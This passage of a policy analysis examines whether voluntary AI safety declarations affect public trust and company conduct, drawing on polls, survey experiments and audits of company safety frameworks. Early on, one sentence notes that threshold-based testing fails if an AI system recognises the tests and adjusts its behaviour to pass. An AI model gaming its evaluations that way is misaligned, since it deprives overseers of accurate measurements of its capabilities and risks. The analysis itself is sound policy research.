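Readers of a published framework cannot force a company to change, but they can make a breach more damaging to it. Rost therefore goes too far in treating disclosure as no remedy when a company governs itself.

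The FDA case also suggests a way to handle revisions to safety policies. Under a "predetermined change control plan", a manufacturer sets out in advance which changes it may make to a device, and any other change triggers a new review. Rost suggests that AI companies' safety policies could fix thresholds and test methods in the same way and refer any departure to an outside regulator. This would stop companies from moving their own thresholds, which the Seoul commitments allow them to do. Rost warns that the method would stop working if an AI system could recognise the tests and adjust its behaviour to pass them.

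## Surveys and experiments on public trust in AI rules

Public trust in AI has not risen steadily since governments started signing safety declarations. In the United States, where pollsters have often repeated the same questions, it has mostly stayed flat or risen and then fallen back. That doesn't show the declarations failed, because trust might have been lower without them. Experiments avoid this problem by randomly choosing which people see a rule or promise, then comparing their answers with those of people who didn't see it. So far, researchers have mostly done this with invented rules and companies.

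The studies also measure different things. Someone can prefer one kind of rule to another, trust a company that has to follow it, or use that company's products, and none of these implies the others. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI and found that researchers often use words such as "attitude", "acceptance" and "trust" interchangeably. They reserve "acceptance" for willingness to use AI and treat trust as one influence on it. The word "trust" appeared an average of more than 100 times per paper, but only about a tenth of the papers specifically studied it. Nearly 60% of the papers relied on ordinary surveys and about 12% on survey experiments.

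### Trends since 2023

Since 2021 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has asked US adults every year how the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) gives the results up to June 2026. The share who were more concerned than excited was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, then jumped to 52% in 2023. Pew took the 2023 reading in the summer, a few months before the Bletchley summit, so the summit can't have caused the jump. The arrival of ChatGPT in late 2022 is a more likely cause. The share has stayed between 50% and 52% since then, and the latest figure, after four summits, is also 52%.

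A person can worry about AI and still think that companies are handling it well, so concern doesn't necessarily mean distrust. Gallup and Bentley University ask Americans more directly how much they trust businesses to use AI responsibly. When they first asked, in May 2023, 21% of the 5,458 adults surveyed said "a lot" or "some". Two years later the figure was 31%, according to Gallup's *Trust in Businesses' Use of AI Improves Slightly*. The Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summits all took place between those two surveys, so someone who saw only the data through 2025 could have credited them with the ten-point gain.

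The gain didn't last, and Gallup reports that trust in businesses' use of AI declined in 2026. The share who do not trust businesses at all rose from 28% in 2025 to 31%, according to Harici's *US public trust in artificial intelligence drops*. Young people are the most suspicious. Bentley University reports that 79% of 18- to 29-year-olds don't trust businesses on AI. In the same age group, the share who think AI does more harm than good went from 30% in 2023 to 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. The dip in 2024 came after Bletchley, but three points is too small a change to support much of a conclusion.

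Trust in regulators has also changed, though mainly along party lines. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* compares 2024 with February 2026. The figures are the percentage of US adults with little or no confidence, and each party's column includes people who lean towards it.

| Little or no confidence in | Year | All | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
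| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 62 | 70 | 54 |
| | 2026 | 67 | 61 | 74 |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59 | 60 | 59 |
| | 2026 | 59 | 53 | 65 |

The presidency changed hands in January 2025, between the two surveys. Democrats' distrust of the government as a regulator rose by 20 points and Republicans' fell by nine. Republicans were already the more trusting party by March 2025, when 54% of them but only 36% of Democrats had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI, according to another Pew survey cited by The Next Web. Overall distrust of companies stayed at 59% only because the parties moved in opposite directions by similar amounts. Many Americans' answers about AI regulators probably depend on who is president. A declaration would need a very large effect on trust to be detectable amid partisan shifts this large.

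Evidence from other countries is thinner. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) found that across 25 countries, a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, against 37% for the United States and 27% for China. The EU has passed a comprehensive binding law on AI, so its lead is consistent with the idea that law earns more trust than promises do, although few respondents can have compared the three powers' AI rules and many may simply have said which power they liked. Pew repeated the survey in 2026 in 37 countries, with more than 50,000 respondents. Lippert (2026), in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, describes growing awareness of AI and, in some places, growing concern. The pattern of trust also varies by country, and The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on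 AI?* (2026) lists Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan and Sri Lanka among the places where people trusted China more. Because Pew added countries, the medians from the two years don't form a trend.

### Why the trends can't settle the matter

A declaration can hardly raise trust directly among people who have never heard of it. No pollster appears to have published figures on how many people know of the Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul commitments or the later texts, but the number is probably small.

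Suppose, for illustration, that learning about a declaration makes people five percentage points more likely to trust AI companies, a respectable effect, and that one person in ten learns about it. National trust would then rise by half a point. With about 3,000 people in each survey, as Gallup had in 2025, sampling error alone can produce a difference of around two points between one survey and the next. The national trend would therefore not reveal the declaration's effect on the people who learned about it.

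A large shift would also be hard to interpret. The surveys are usually a year apart, and in any of those years people also tried chatbots, read about job losses and voted in elections. No similar country went through the same years without any declarations, so nobody can separate the effect of the declarations from that of everything else. A summit might even lower trust at first by drawing attention to dangers people had not considered. The Bletchley signatories, for example, told the public that AI could cause catastrophic harm.

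None of these surveys covers the two documents from late 2026. Pollsters had finished their fieldwork before Macron launched the Paris Call in November.

### Wanting rules and using AI anyway

Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI in October 2026, up from 60% in December 2025, while 12% wanted less. Hostility to AI can't fully explain this, because 62% of frequent users and 57% of people who love AI also want more regulation.

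Navigator Research also asked people to choose the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI. Independent experts outside government and the industry got 48%, and a new federal agency similar to the Food and Drug Administration got 33%. AI companies and an international organisation each got 21%, and 17% of people trusted none of the options. These results are unfavourable for the Seoul commitments, under which the companies set and apply their own danger thresholds, but slightly encouraging for any future declaration that gives outside evaluators real power.

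Chatbot use in the US has grown without a general rise in trust. Ground News' *Americans and AI 2026* summarises a Pew report that found 49% of US adults used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024. Over roughly the same period, the share with little or no confidence in AI companies stayed at 59%.

People evidently adopted chatbots without first trusting them, which is a problem for officials who want declarations to build trust so that people will adopt AI, as the Paris Call's signatories do. The officials could reply that people risk little by trying a chatbot, but will want more assurance before they let AI diagnose an illness or manage their savings. That seems reasonable, but it would mean we can learn little from surveys of chatbot use about the kind of adoption the officials have in mind.

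Survey findings differ on how trust relates to support for AI regulation. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a nationally representative American survey from 2023 and found that people who trusted the government were more likely to support regulation, while people who trusted AI companies were less likely to. These correlations don't show that increasing someone's trust in a company would reduce their support for regulation. A later survey of seven countries, by the political scientists Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg, found no significant link between support for regulation and trust in either government or technology firms. The two surveys used different questions and covered different countries, and either difference could explain the conflicting results.

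### Which rules people prefer

The same seven-country survey included a conjoint experiment, in which people chose between pairs of options whose features varied at random. This lets researchers estimate how much each feature affects the choice. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in December 2025, with at least 2,000 each in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States.

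Each person saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each for the workplace, policing and warfare. Each proposal would strengthen either people's safety or technological innovation. Either government authorities or technology firms would develop it, and it would apply either nationally or internationally. People chose one proposal from each pair and rated both from 1 to 7.

Respondents chose safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals. They preferred government to company authority, and international to national rules, by only about three points each. Even the less popular options had average ratings above the middle of the scale, so people would apparently accept many kinds of regulation, including some they would not choose.

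The 12-point gap understates how strongly people preferred safety when they had to choose between it and innovation. In about 43% of pairs, both proposals had the same aim, so the aim couldn't affect the choice. If p is the share of choices that went to safety in the remaining 57%, the overall gap is 0.57 × (2p − 1). Setting this equal to 0.12 gives a p of about 0.6, so people chose safety about three times in five. The same calculation for government against technology firms gives about 0.53, so people split almost evenly over which should write the rules.

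The averages also hide differences between countries:

| Country | Safety or innovation | Government or technology firms | International or national |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
| China | No significant preference | Government | National |
| Germany | Safety, strongly | Government | International |
| India | Safety, modestly | No significant preference | International |
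| South Africa | Safety | No significant preference | International |
| United Kingdom | Safety, strongly | Government | International |
| United States | Safety, strongly | Government | No clear preference |

China's result on safety was in the same direction as other countries' but narrowly missed statistical significance. Results also varied by subject, and people showed no clear preference between government and firms for AI in the workplace. Well-educated, well-paid people in managerial or professional jobs cared less than others about safety relative to innovation, and more about having government in charge. The people who draft AI declarations presumably come from this group, so they may slightly misjudge what will reassure the public.

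Lundgren and Tallberg argue that rules matching public preferences are more likely to earn trust. The claim is plausible, and they cite earlier research for it, but their own experiment measured only preferences. They also acknowledge that they reduced a complicated subject to three choices and asked at a single point in time. Most important for judging declarations, they didn't vary whether a rule was binding. Respondents had to guess whether a "regulation" that technology firms develop was an enforceable industry code or a list of good intentions.

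König, Wurster and Siewert (2023), in *Sustainability challenges of artificial intelligence and Citizens' regulatory preferences*, surveyed 1,025 people in Germany about regulating the transparency and energy use of AI assistants. On a five-point scale, average support for soft (non-binding) regulation was 3.9 for transparency and 3.8 for energy use, compared with 3.5 and 3.6 for hard (binding) regulation. The differences were small but statistically clear.

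König and colleagues counted information, labels and positive incentives as soft measures, and legal standards, bans and negative incentives as hard ones. Support for soft measures therefore doesn't necessarily mean support for voluntary declarations, or conflict with the Germans' preference for government authority in the seven-country experiment. A German who likes the idea of an energy label on an AI assistant may not want the manufacturer to decide what goes on it. Respondents also rated each measure separately, so they could support both a label and a ban, and many evidently supported both kinds of measure.

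People who trusted technology companies more were more likely to support soft regulation, but this trust had no significant link to support for hard regulation. Trust in government and parliament was not linked to support for either. Because this was a survey, not an experiment, the companies' good reputation may have made people content with soft rules, or a generally relaxed attitude may have produced both the trust and the support. König and colleagues suggest that people may prefer soft measures when they don't see an immediate threat. If so, the result may not apply to the severe risks in the Seoul commitments. The paper was also submitted in June 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

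### What makes people trust a company

A study of financial technology seems to be the closest test so far of whether a company's promises earn trust. In *Varieties of regulatory regimes and their effect on citizens' trust in firms* (2023), Maman, Feldman and Levi-Faur ran two survey experiments with 1,195 people. They tested how far people would trust a financial technology firm under different regulatory designs, from traditional state regulation to forms that rely more on firms or other private bodies.

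Maman and colleagues found that trust in the firm fell when alternatives replaced traditional regulation. When trust in the regulator was high, however, trust in the firm increased even under a lighter design in which the regulator relied on pledges. The researchers conclude that a government wanting to reduce the burden of regulation should first make its regulators trustworthy.

Supporters of AI declarations can cite this finding as evidence that pledges can raise trust, but critics can respond that the pledges did so only with a trusted regulator behind them. The Seoul commitments have no regulator behind them. Even if the United States appointed one, many Americans might not trust it, because two-thirds have little or no confidence in their government's ability to regulate AI effectively.

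But Maman and colleagues compared pledges with full state regulation. In most countries in 2023, the realistic alternative to a pledge from frontier AI companies was no specific rule. A pledge could easily earn less trust than a law but more than no rule. People are also used to financial firms being supervised, which may have made the regulator in the experiment more credible.

Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025), in *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, recruited 600 people in Singapore in February 2024 and asked each to rate how much they trusted the unnamed AI companies described in 40 short profiles. The first 13 profiles were for practice. The profiles varied in the company's openness about its technology, its concern for society, the standards it followed, its training data and the technology's reliability.

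Openness had the largest effect. A company that fully explained how its technology worked scored 1.82 points higher than one that explained nothing, and a company that gave selective explanations scored 0.87 points higher. A company that considered its technology's benefits for society and used customers' feedback scored 1.52 points higher than one that did neither. Technology that worked well in many different complex environments scored only 0.14 points higher than technology that coped with standard ones. Prissé and colleagues think participants took adequate performance for granted.

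The result for standards is the most relevant to declarations. A company that followed national industry standards scored 0.47 points higher than one that followed its own internal standards, and a company that followed international standards scored 0.62 points higher. International standards therefore added only 0.15 points over national ones. The safety frameworks that companies wrote after Seoul probably fall between internal and international standards, since each company writes its own under an international text. Prissé and colleagues didn't include a company with no standards, so their results can't show whether internal standards are better than none.

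Participants were also told as fact that the company "adheres to" its standards. Outside an experiment, people know at most that a company has promised to adhere to them, and have to decide whether to believe it. The profiles were a few bare statements, and participants saw so many profiles that they could hardly miss what changed from one to the next. The participants came from Telegram groups and probably included a higher share of students than the general population. For these reasons, the ranking of traits is more convincing than the size of the effects.

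People responded much less when researchers described safeguards for government projects. In *Governmental AI projects and perceived trustworthiness*, Kleizen, van Dooren and Verhoest ran two experiments on the Belgian federal government's use of AI. All participants read about three projects to spot damaged roads, predict tax fraud and follow crowds at events through their mobile phones. They also read that independent experts had questions about privacy and data security.

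Some participants then learned about safeguards. In the first experiment, these included independent data lawyers who would supervise the projects, a rule that the AI's decisions must be completely explainable, and limits on the data the government could use. In the second experiment, officials would review every AI-based decision, check projects for discrimination, and record all access to sensitive data. The researchers combined these texts in different ways to form 12 groups in the first experiment and eight in the second.

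The texts made little difference. Information about fairness and technical robustness may have helped slightly in the second experiment, but the effect wasn't robust. People's existing views mattered far more. Those who worried about privacy were consistently less trusting, less supportive of the projects and less willing to give data. Concern about discrimination also went with lower trust and support, but not with less willingness to give data, so trust and behaviour again diverged.

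The Belgian results may differ from Singapore's because people have long experience of their own government and none of an unnamed company, so a new sentence can more easily change their view of the company. Another possible reason is that Kleizen and colleagues gave all participants a reason for doubt before reassuring them, which is closer to how people encounter news about AI. The Belgian results are probably the better guide to declarations signed by OpenAI or Google, because many people already have opinions about those companies.

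Kleizen and colleagues still see a use for ethical guidelines. In their interviews, campaign groups tended to judge government AI by well-known scandals and paid little attention to a particular project's safeguards. Guidelines that prevent scandals could therefore protect trust over many years, even if hardly anyone reads them. AI declarations might do the same, but only if they change what companies do. An experiment that lasts a few minutes can't detect an effect on trust that takes years to appear.

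### How to test a real declaration

No published experiment appears to have shown people a real AI safety declaration, but some have examined related questions. In *Designing for trust*, Leidorf-Tidå and König reason that most citizens can't judge an AI system for themselves and have to depend on whoever oversees it. Their conjoint experiment examines which type of regulatory regime people expect to be most effective. In *Which Agency to Regulate AI?*, Rozas and Pérez-Durán showed 1,200 people in Spain possible designs for a European AI agency and varied, among other things, whether it had binding authority. Researchers could vary the same feature in an experiment on declarations.

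A good test would randomly assign people to read one of five texts of similar length:

- a neutral description of the AI industry
- an accurate summary of the Bletchley Declaration
- an accurate summary of the Seoul commitments, naming the companies that signed
- the same summary of Seoul, with the added information that companies set their own thresholds and that no outside body enforces them
- a law that imposes the Seoul duties on the same companies.

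Comparing the Seoul commitments with the neutral text would show whether the commitments raise trust, and comparing them with the law would show how much trust depends on enforcement. Adding the information would test whether any gain survives the first critical news story. If Bletchley raised trust as much as Seoul, people would be responding to the existence of a declaration rather than to what companies had promised.

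Researchers should ask separately about trust in companies that signed a declaration, trust in companies that didn't, trust in government, and support for binding law. They should also observe behaviour, for instance by giving participants a task with a signatory's chatbot and recording how often they check its answers. Asking the same people again a month later would show whether the effect lasted.

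The experiment would have to be large. If 31% of people in the neutral group trusted AI companies, researchers would need about 1,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point rise at the usual 5% significance level. That makes 7,000 people for five groups. To detect a two-point rise, they would need about 8,500 per group. A small study that found no rise would therefore not rule one out.

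Even a large experiment would measure the effect on people who had just read the text, so researchers would also need to find out how many people hear of a declaration in ordinary life. Existing data could help measure the effect outside the laboratory. The polling company Morning Consult continuously tracks whether people trust particular AI brands "to do the right thing", with 700 to 5,000 responses per brand per month in each country (Laughlin, 2026, *AI Trust Report 2026*). OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Call, while Google and Meta did not. If trust in the signatories rose relative to the others after 9 November 2026, that would be better evidence than a national trend. It would still be imperfect, because companies chose whether to sign, and a scandal or a popular new model at any of the five could easily outweigh the effect.

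## Scores of what AI companies did after they signed

Researchers can rarely check AI companies' internal practices to see whether they keep their promises, so they score what the companies publish. An assessor splits a commitment into questions, searches a company's policies and technical reports for answers, awards points and adds them up. The total measures how much evidence of compliance the company has made public, so a company can lose points for work it did but never described, or gain them for a policy that its staff ignore.

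A high score also doesn't show that signing changed what the company does, because a company gets the same points for practices it followed before it signed. Assessors can look for an effect by comparing a company's practices with its own earlier ones and with those of similar companies that didn't sign.

### The White House commitments

Seven companies made eight commitments to the White House in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to:

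- have staff and outsiders test models for dangers such as help with weapons or cyberattacks
- share information about risks with governments and each other
- protect unreleased model weights, including against theft by insiders
- reward outsiders who find and report flaws
- develop ways to show that AI made a sound or image
- report publicly on models' capabilities, limitations and suitable uses
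- research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
- build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges, and help people learn about the technology.

The July version covered only models more powerful than GPT-4 and every other model then released, so a July signatory that never built one could keep its commitments without doing anything. The September version covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best. The White House also did not set up any way to check what the companies did.

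*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. It assessed each company's main model, even if that model wasn't powerful enough for the commitments to cover it. It used only the companies' own documents, excluding leaks and press reports.

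One indicator measures whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with misuse of its products. To get the point, a company had to identify such a team and show in its documents that the team had adequate resources or the authority to act. Google and Inflection got it because they had built trust and safety checks into their launch process and let the teams use a full range of tools against malicious users. The other 14 companies, including OpenAI, got zero. OpenAI's team may have had plenty of authority, but Wang and colleagues found no document showing this.

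Two researchers scored every indicator separately, and the whole group settled their disagreements. The two initially agreed on 363 of 480 scores, or 76%. They would have agreed on about half of these yes-or-no questions by chance, so the commitments were fairly hard to interpret even for people who had studied them closely.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators (83%), ahead of Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which also helps them sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, because both had agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute direct access to their models.

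Companies did worst on the security of model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven of them got zero, and none got full marks. Some of the eleven largely don't develop models, so the commitment hardly applied to them. Others may have had good defences but kept quiet about them because a detailed description would help a thief, so the zeros are better evidence of poor disclosure than of poor security. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators, so companies can disclose something about their security without weakening it.

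Some points were easy to earn. Eight of the companies make no audio or image models, yet got full marks for labelling AI-made sounds and images. Leaving those indicators out for these eight lowers the overall average from 53% to 50%. Wang and colleagues also credited any constructive step, even if the company did something else that contradicted it. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

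An earlier review gives a rough baseline. On 27 October 2023, days before the Bletchley summit, the British government published 42 recommended practices for frontier AI safety, and six companies released their safety policies at its request. *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, compared the policies with the recommended practices. The 15 researchers gave a company two points for each practice it met and one for each it might have met. Anthropic scored 82%, Google DeepMind and Microsoft 75%, OpenAI 74%, Amazon 58% and Meta 48%.

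None of the six companies invited outsiders to examine its training data, and none had prepared to withdraw a model quickly in the worst case. All six met the recommendation to conduct safety research, so the reviewers thought the government might have worded it too loosely. Anthropic lost points partly because it apparently thought a question about training data was about users' data. A misunderstanding like that lowers a company's score but is weak evidence of how the company behaves.

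These companies had not yet signed anything at an international summit, so their scores can't be a result of the Bletchley or Seoul documents. But the review doesn't give a baseline from before any commitments, because all six had made the White House commitments three months earlier.

### Counting safety frameworks

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework by February 2025 is easier to audit, because assessors can simply count the documents.

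Three of the eventual twenty signatories had already published the kind of framework they promised at Seoul. Anthropic published the first version of its framework in September 2023, according to *Published company policies* by METR, an American nonprofit that tests frontier models and introduced the idea of such frameworks that year. When Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues did their review a month later, OpenAI had announced a team to write one and Google DeepMind said it was preparing its own. OpenAI published its framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, days before the summit.

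By March 2025, just after the deadline, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed policies from twelve companies. The additions were Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia and xAI, whose policy was still a draft. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The other six signatories (01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI) had published nothing.

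In December 2025, METR listed the same twelve companies, and the same six were missing. Nobody appears to have published a full count since. But the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers nine large developers, shows that Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had not published a framework in June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline.

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, applied a stricter test than METR, grading the sixteen original signatories on whether they had publicly done everything the Seoul text asked. It found that ten had not, and gave six of them an F. The highest grade was Anthropic's B-. By METR's count, 60% of the signatories had published a framework. Meta and xAI are on METR's list of companies with frameworks and also on the Midas Project's list of companies that fell short, since a company can publish a framework that leaves out part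 of what it promised.

The number of frameworks rose from three before the summit to twelve after it, but the summit probably didn't cause all nine of the new ones. The British government had been asking for such policies since October 2023, and developers could copy the examples that Anthropic and OpenAI had already published. Companies that already planned to publish a framework also had more reason to sign, because the promise required little extra of them. If five of the nine companies would have published without signing, for example, the summit produced four frameworks.

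The timing suggests that the summit had some effect. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published frameworks in February 2025, the month of the deadline, and no other signatory published one in the rest of that year. If companies had written frameworks only because they found them useful, they would probably have published them at more evenly spread times. The deadline very likely led some companies to publish sooner, and it may have led a few to publish who otherwise never would have.

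Developers that didn't sign could help to settle the matter, but there are few of them. METR's list contains no company that had not signed. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, name Alibaba and DeepSeek as developers that neither signed at Seoul nor published a framework. That looks like evidence for the commitments until we separate the Chinese companies from the rest:

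| Group | Companies | With a framework, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese signatories (01.AI, MiniMax, Zhipu) | 3 | 0 |
| Chinese non-signatories (Alibaba, DeepSeek) | 2 | 0 |
| Signatories from elsewhere | 17 | 12 |

Among the Chinese developers, signing made no visible difference. Outside China, most of the leading frontier developers signed, so there are almost no non-signers to compare them with. A company's country therefore explains the pattern at least as well as its signature. The Future of Life Institute points out that Chinese developers already have to remove unlawful AI-generated content and report it to the authorities. They may therefore see less reason to publish voluntary safety policies too.

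DeepSeek isn't a clear case of a company that made no promise, because in December 2024 it and sixteen other Chinese companies signed industry commitments that closely resemble the Seoul text. Stelling and colleagues cite the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, as saying that the signatories would develop safety frameworks. In late 2025, Stelling and colleagues looked for these frameworks and couldn't find any. The companies may have written some for internal use or for officials, but outsiders can't assess those. The Chinese commitments have so far produced less public evidence than the Seoul ones.

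### What the frameworks contain

The Seoul text requires companies to set risk thresholds and promise to stop at them, but a company can publish a framework that lacks one or both. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), nine of the twelve frameworks set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine give conditions for halting deployment, and eight give conditions for halting development.

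Only the frameworks of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI contain all three elements, so just six of the twenty signatories had put the central promise made in Seoul into a published policy. Cohere's framework contains none of the three and concentrates on harms such as malware and illegal discrimination. METR notes only whether an element is present, so even a vague or heavily qualified condition counts.

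Stelling and colleagues, who work at the nonprofit SaferAI, tried to measure quality as well. They drew 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and scored each framework from 0% to 100% on every criterion. They grouped the criteria under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole process. Anthropic scored 26%, 21%, 41% and 49%, for an average of 34%.

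One criterion is whether a company describes the most risk it is willing to accept. Meta got 75% for listing the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent in each area. xAI got 50% because it gave a figure for misuse (more than a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage) but nothing for loss of control. Google DeepMind got 10% for referring to "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it.

Anthropic had the highest overall score at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, G42 at 24%, Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%. Cohere had the lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. These scores come from the revised version of March 2026, which changed little; the original gave Anthropic 35%. Both versions assess Anthropic's May 2025 policy, not the one it released in February 2026.

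Stelling and colleagues call their criteria aspirational, and no company had promised to manage risk like a nuclear power station, so Anthropic's score does not mean that it kept a third of its promises. The comparison between companies is more damaging. A company that copied the best provision any rival had written for each criterion would score 51%, nearly three times the median. Most companies could therefore improve their frameworks a great deal without waiting for better science.

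On other criteria, no company set a good example for the others to copy. None stated what probability of catastrophe it would consider unacceptable. None set a measurable target for its safeguards, such as a limit on the share of attempts to bypass them that succeed. None promised not to interfere with the findings of outside evaluators.

No company got more than 50% for its policy on pausing development. xAI was among the four that reached 50%, although it says only that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system in some circumstances. METR doesn't list xAI among the companies with conditions for halting development. Two experienced groups of assessors therefore disagreed about whether xAI's policy contained one of the most important promises made at Seoul.

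### Grades for wider conduct

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, grades companies on more than their frameworks. The latest edition of its index, from July 2026, covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six areas, including testing, harms that have already happened, governance and openness. The institute's staff gathered public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent the companies a survey, which five of them answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew, each deciding how much weight to give each indicator.

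Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers also criticized Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping earlier pledges to pause if their models came close to danger thresholds.

Eight of the companies had also appeared in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) the previous December. Their average score had fallen from 1.56 to 1.39 by July, on a scale that runs to 4.3. Most of the fall came from xAI and DeepSeek, while Meta improved. But the institute had added indicators on major safety incidents and military use, and one new expert had joined the panel, so the same conduct could have earned a different grade in July than in December.

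Some of the evidence behind the grades is more useful than the grades, because it covers what companies did as well as what they wrote. The Future of Life Institute records that, two years after Seoul, Anthropic and Meta had implemented most of the safeguards in their frameworks, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were still doing so. OpenAI disclosed that it had used a model widely inside the company for some time before outsiders finished testing it. Almost no company had an independent body review its safety evaluations, and developers paid some of the outsiders who tested their models. Much of this comes from the companies' own answers, which the institute couldn't verify.

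Companies also report on themselves under the code of conduct that the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, adopted in 2023 through its Hiroshima AI Process. The code contains eleven commitments, including ones on risk management, data protection and transparency. Since February 2025, developers have been able to answer a common questionnaire about seven areas of their safety work, including risk assessment, security and incident handling. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that advises on economic policy, publishes the answers in full.

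Of the nine companies in the index, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind filed substantive reports. Meta, xAI and Mistral are based in G7 countries and filed nothing, and the remaining three are Chinese. Because all companies that file answer the same questions, readers can compare them more easily than from separate safety frameworks. But each company describes its own conduct, and the index checks only whether it submitted a report. The three that filed are also the three that had safety frameworks before Seoul, so among these nine, only companies that were already relatively open have provided information through the questionnaire.

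### How far to believe the scores

The level of a company's score depends heavily on who designed the test. Six companies appear in at least three of the assessments:

| Company | British practices, October 2023 | White House commitments, end of 2024 | SaferAI criteria, October 2025 | AI Safety Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 74% | 83% | 33% | C |
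| Google DeepMind (Google for the White House) | 75% | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 75% | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Amazon | 58% | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | 48% | 67% | 21% | D+ |

Anthropic's score fell by more than half between 2024 and 2025 because SaferAI set a harder test. Meta's rise from 48% to 67% likewise isn't evidence of progress, because the British list and the White House commitments cover different practices.

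The order of the companies is more consistent, with some exceptions. Meta comes slightly ahead of Google DeepMind in SaferAI's assessment but well behind it in the index. Stelling and colleagues explain that they read only the frameworks, where Meta describes its threat analysis in more detail, while other assessors also count published research and reports on individual models.

Agreement between the assessors is also weaker evidence than it appears, because they share people and material. The Future of Life Institute took its indicators for safety frameworks, and some of the underlying evidence, from SaferAI. It also used a tracker of safety research by Zach Stein-Perlman, who co-wrote the Leverhulme review. SaferAI helped G42 write its safety framework, then ranked that framework third of twelve. SaferAI disclosed this, and G42 may well have deserved the rank, but help from an assessor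 gives a company an advantage.

The assessors also have their own views on AI policy. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the Future of Life Institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic risk, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. One indicator in the index is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it would be safe. A company could decline to endorse that statement and still keep every promise it had made. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises developers who release their models' weights and let customers add the safeguards they need. That is a fair criticism of some indicators, but it doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published the framework it promised at Seoul.

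The index also gives companies credit for signing voluntary commitments, so it would be circular to cite a signatory's higher grade as proof that signing improves conduct.

Unpublished practice could change the results in either direction. If companies had in fact kept every promise that scored zero in the audit of the White House commitments, the true average would be 100%, not 53%. If they described practices that they didn't follow, it could be below 53%. Companies like to publicise good news, so silence is usually some evidence that there is little to report. This reasoning is weakest for security, where even a careful company has reason to say little. It may also be weak for Mistral, which has signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Signatories agree to give their safety frameworks to EU officials, so Mistral may have one that the public can't see. An unpublished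 framework wouldn't fulfil the promise to publish, but it could make the company safer.

The most serious difficulty is that careful companies may have been the first to sign. In the White House audit, the July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September signatories 45%. The July group had two more months to act, but both groups had over 15 months before the cut-off, so the extra time probably explains little. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July group's ordinary business practices fitted the commitments better. Six of the seven companies in that group belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safe frontier AI, and they averaged 74%. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, below the September group's average. One company can't prove much, but Inflection's result fits the view that early signing reflected how careful companies already were more than it made them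 careful.

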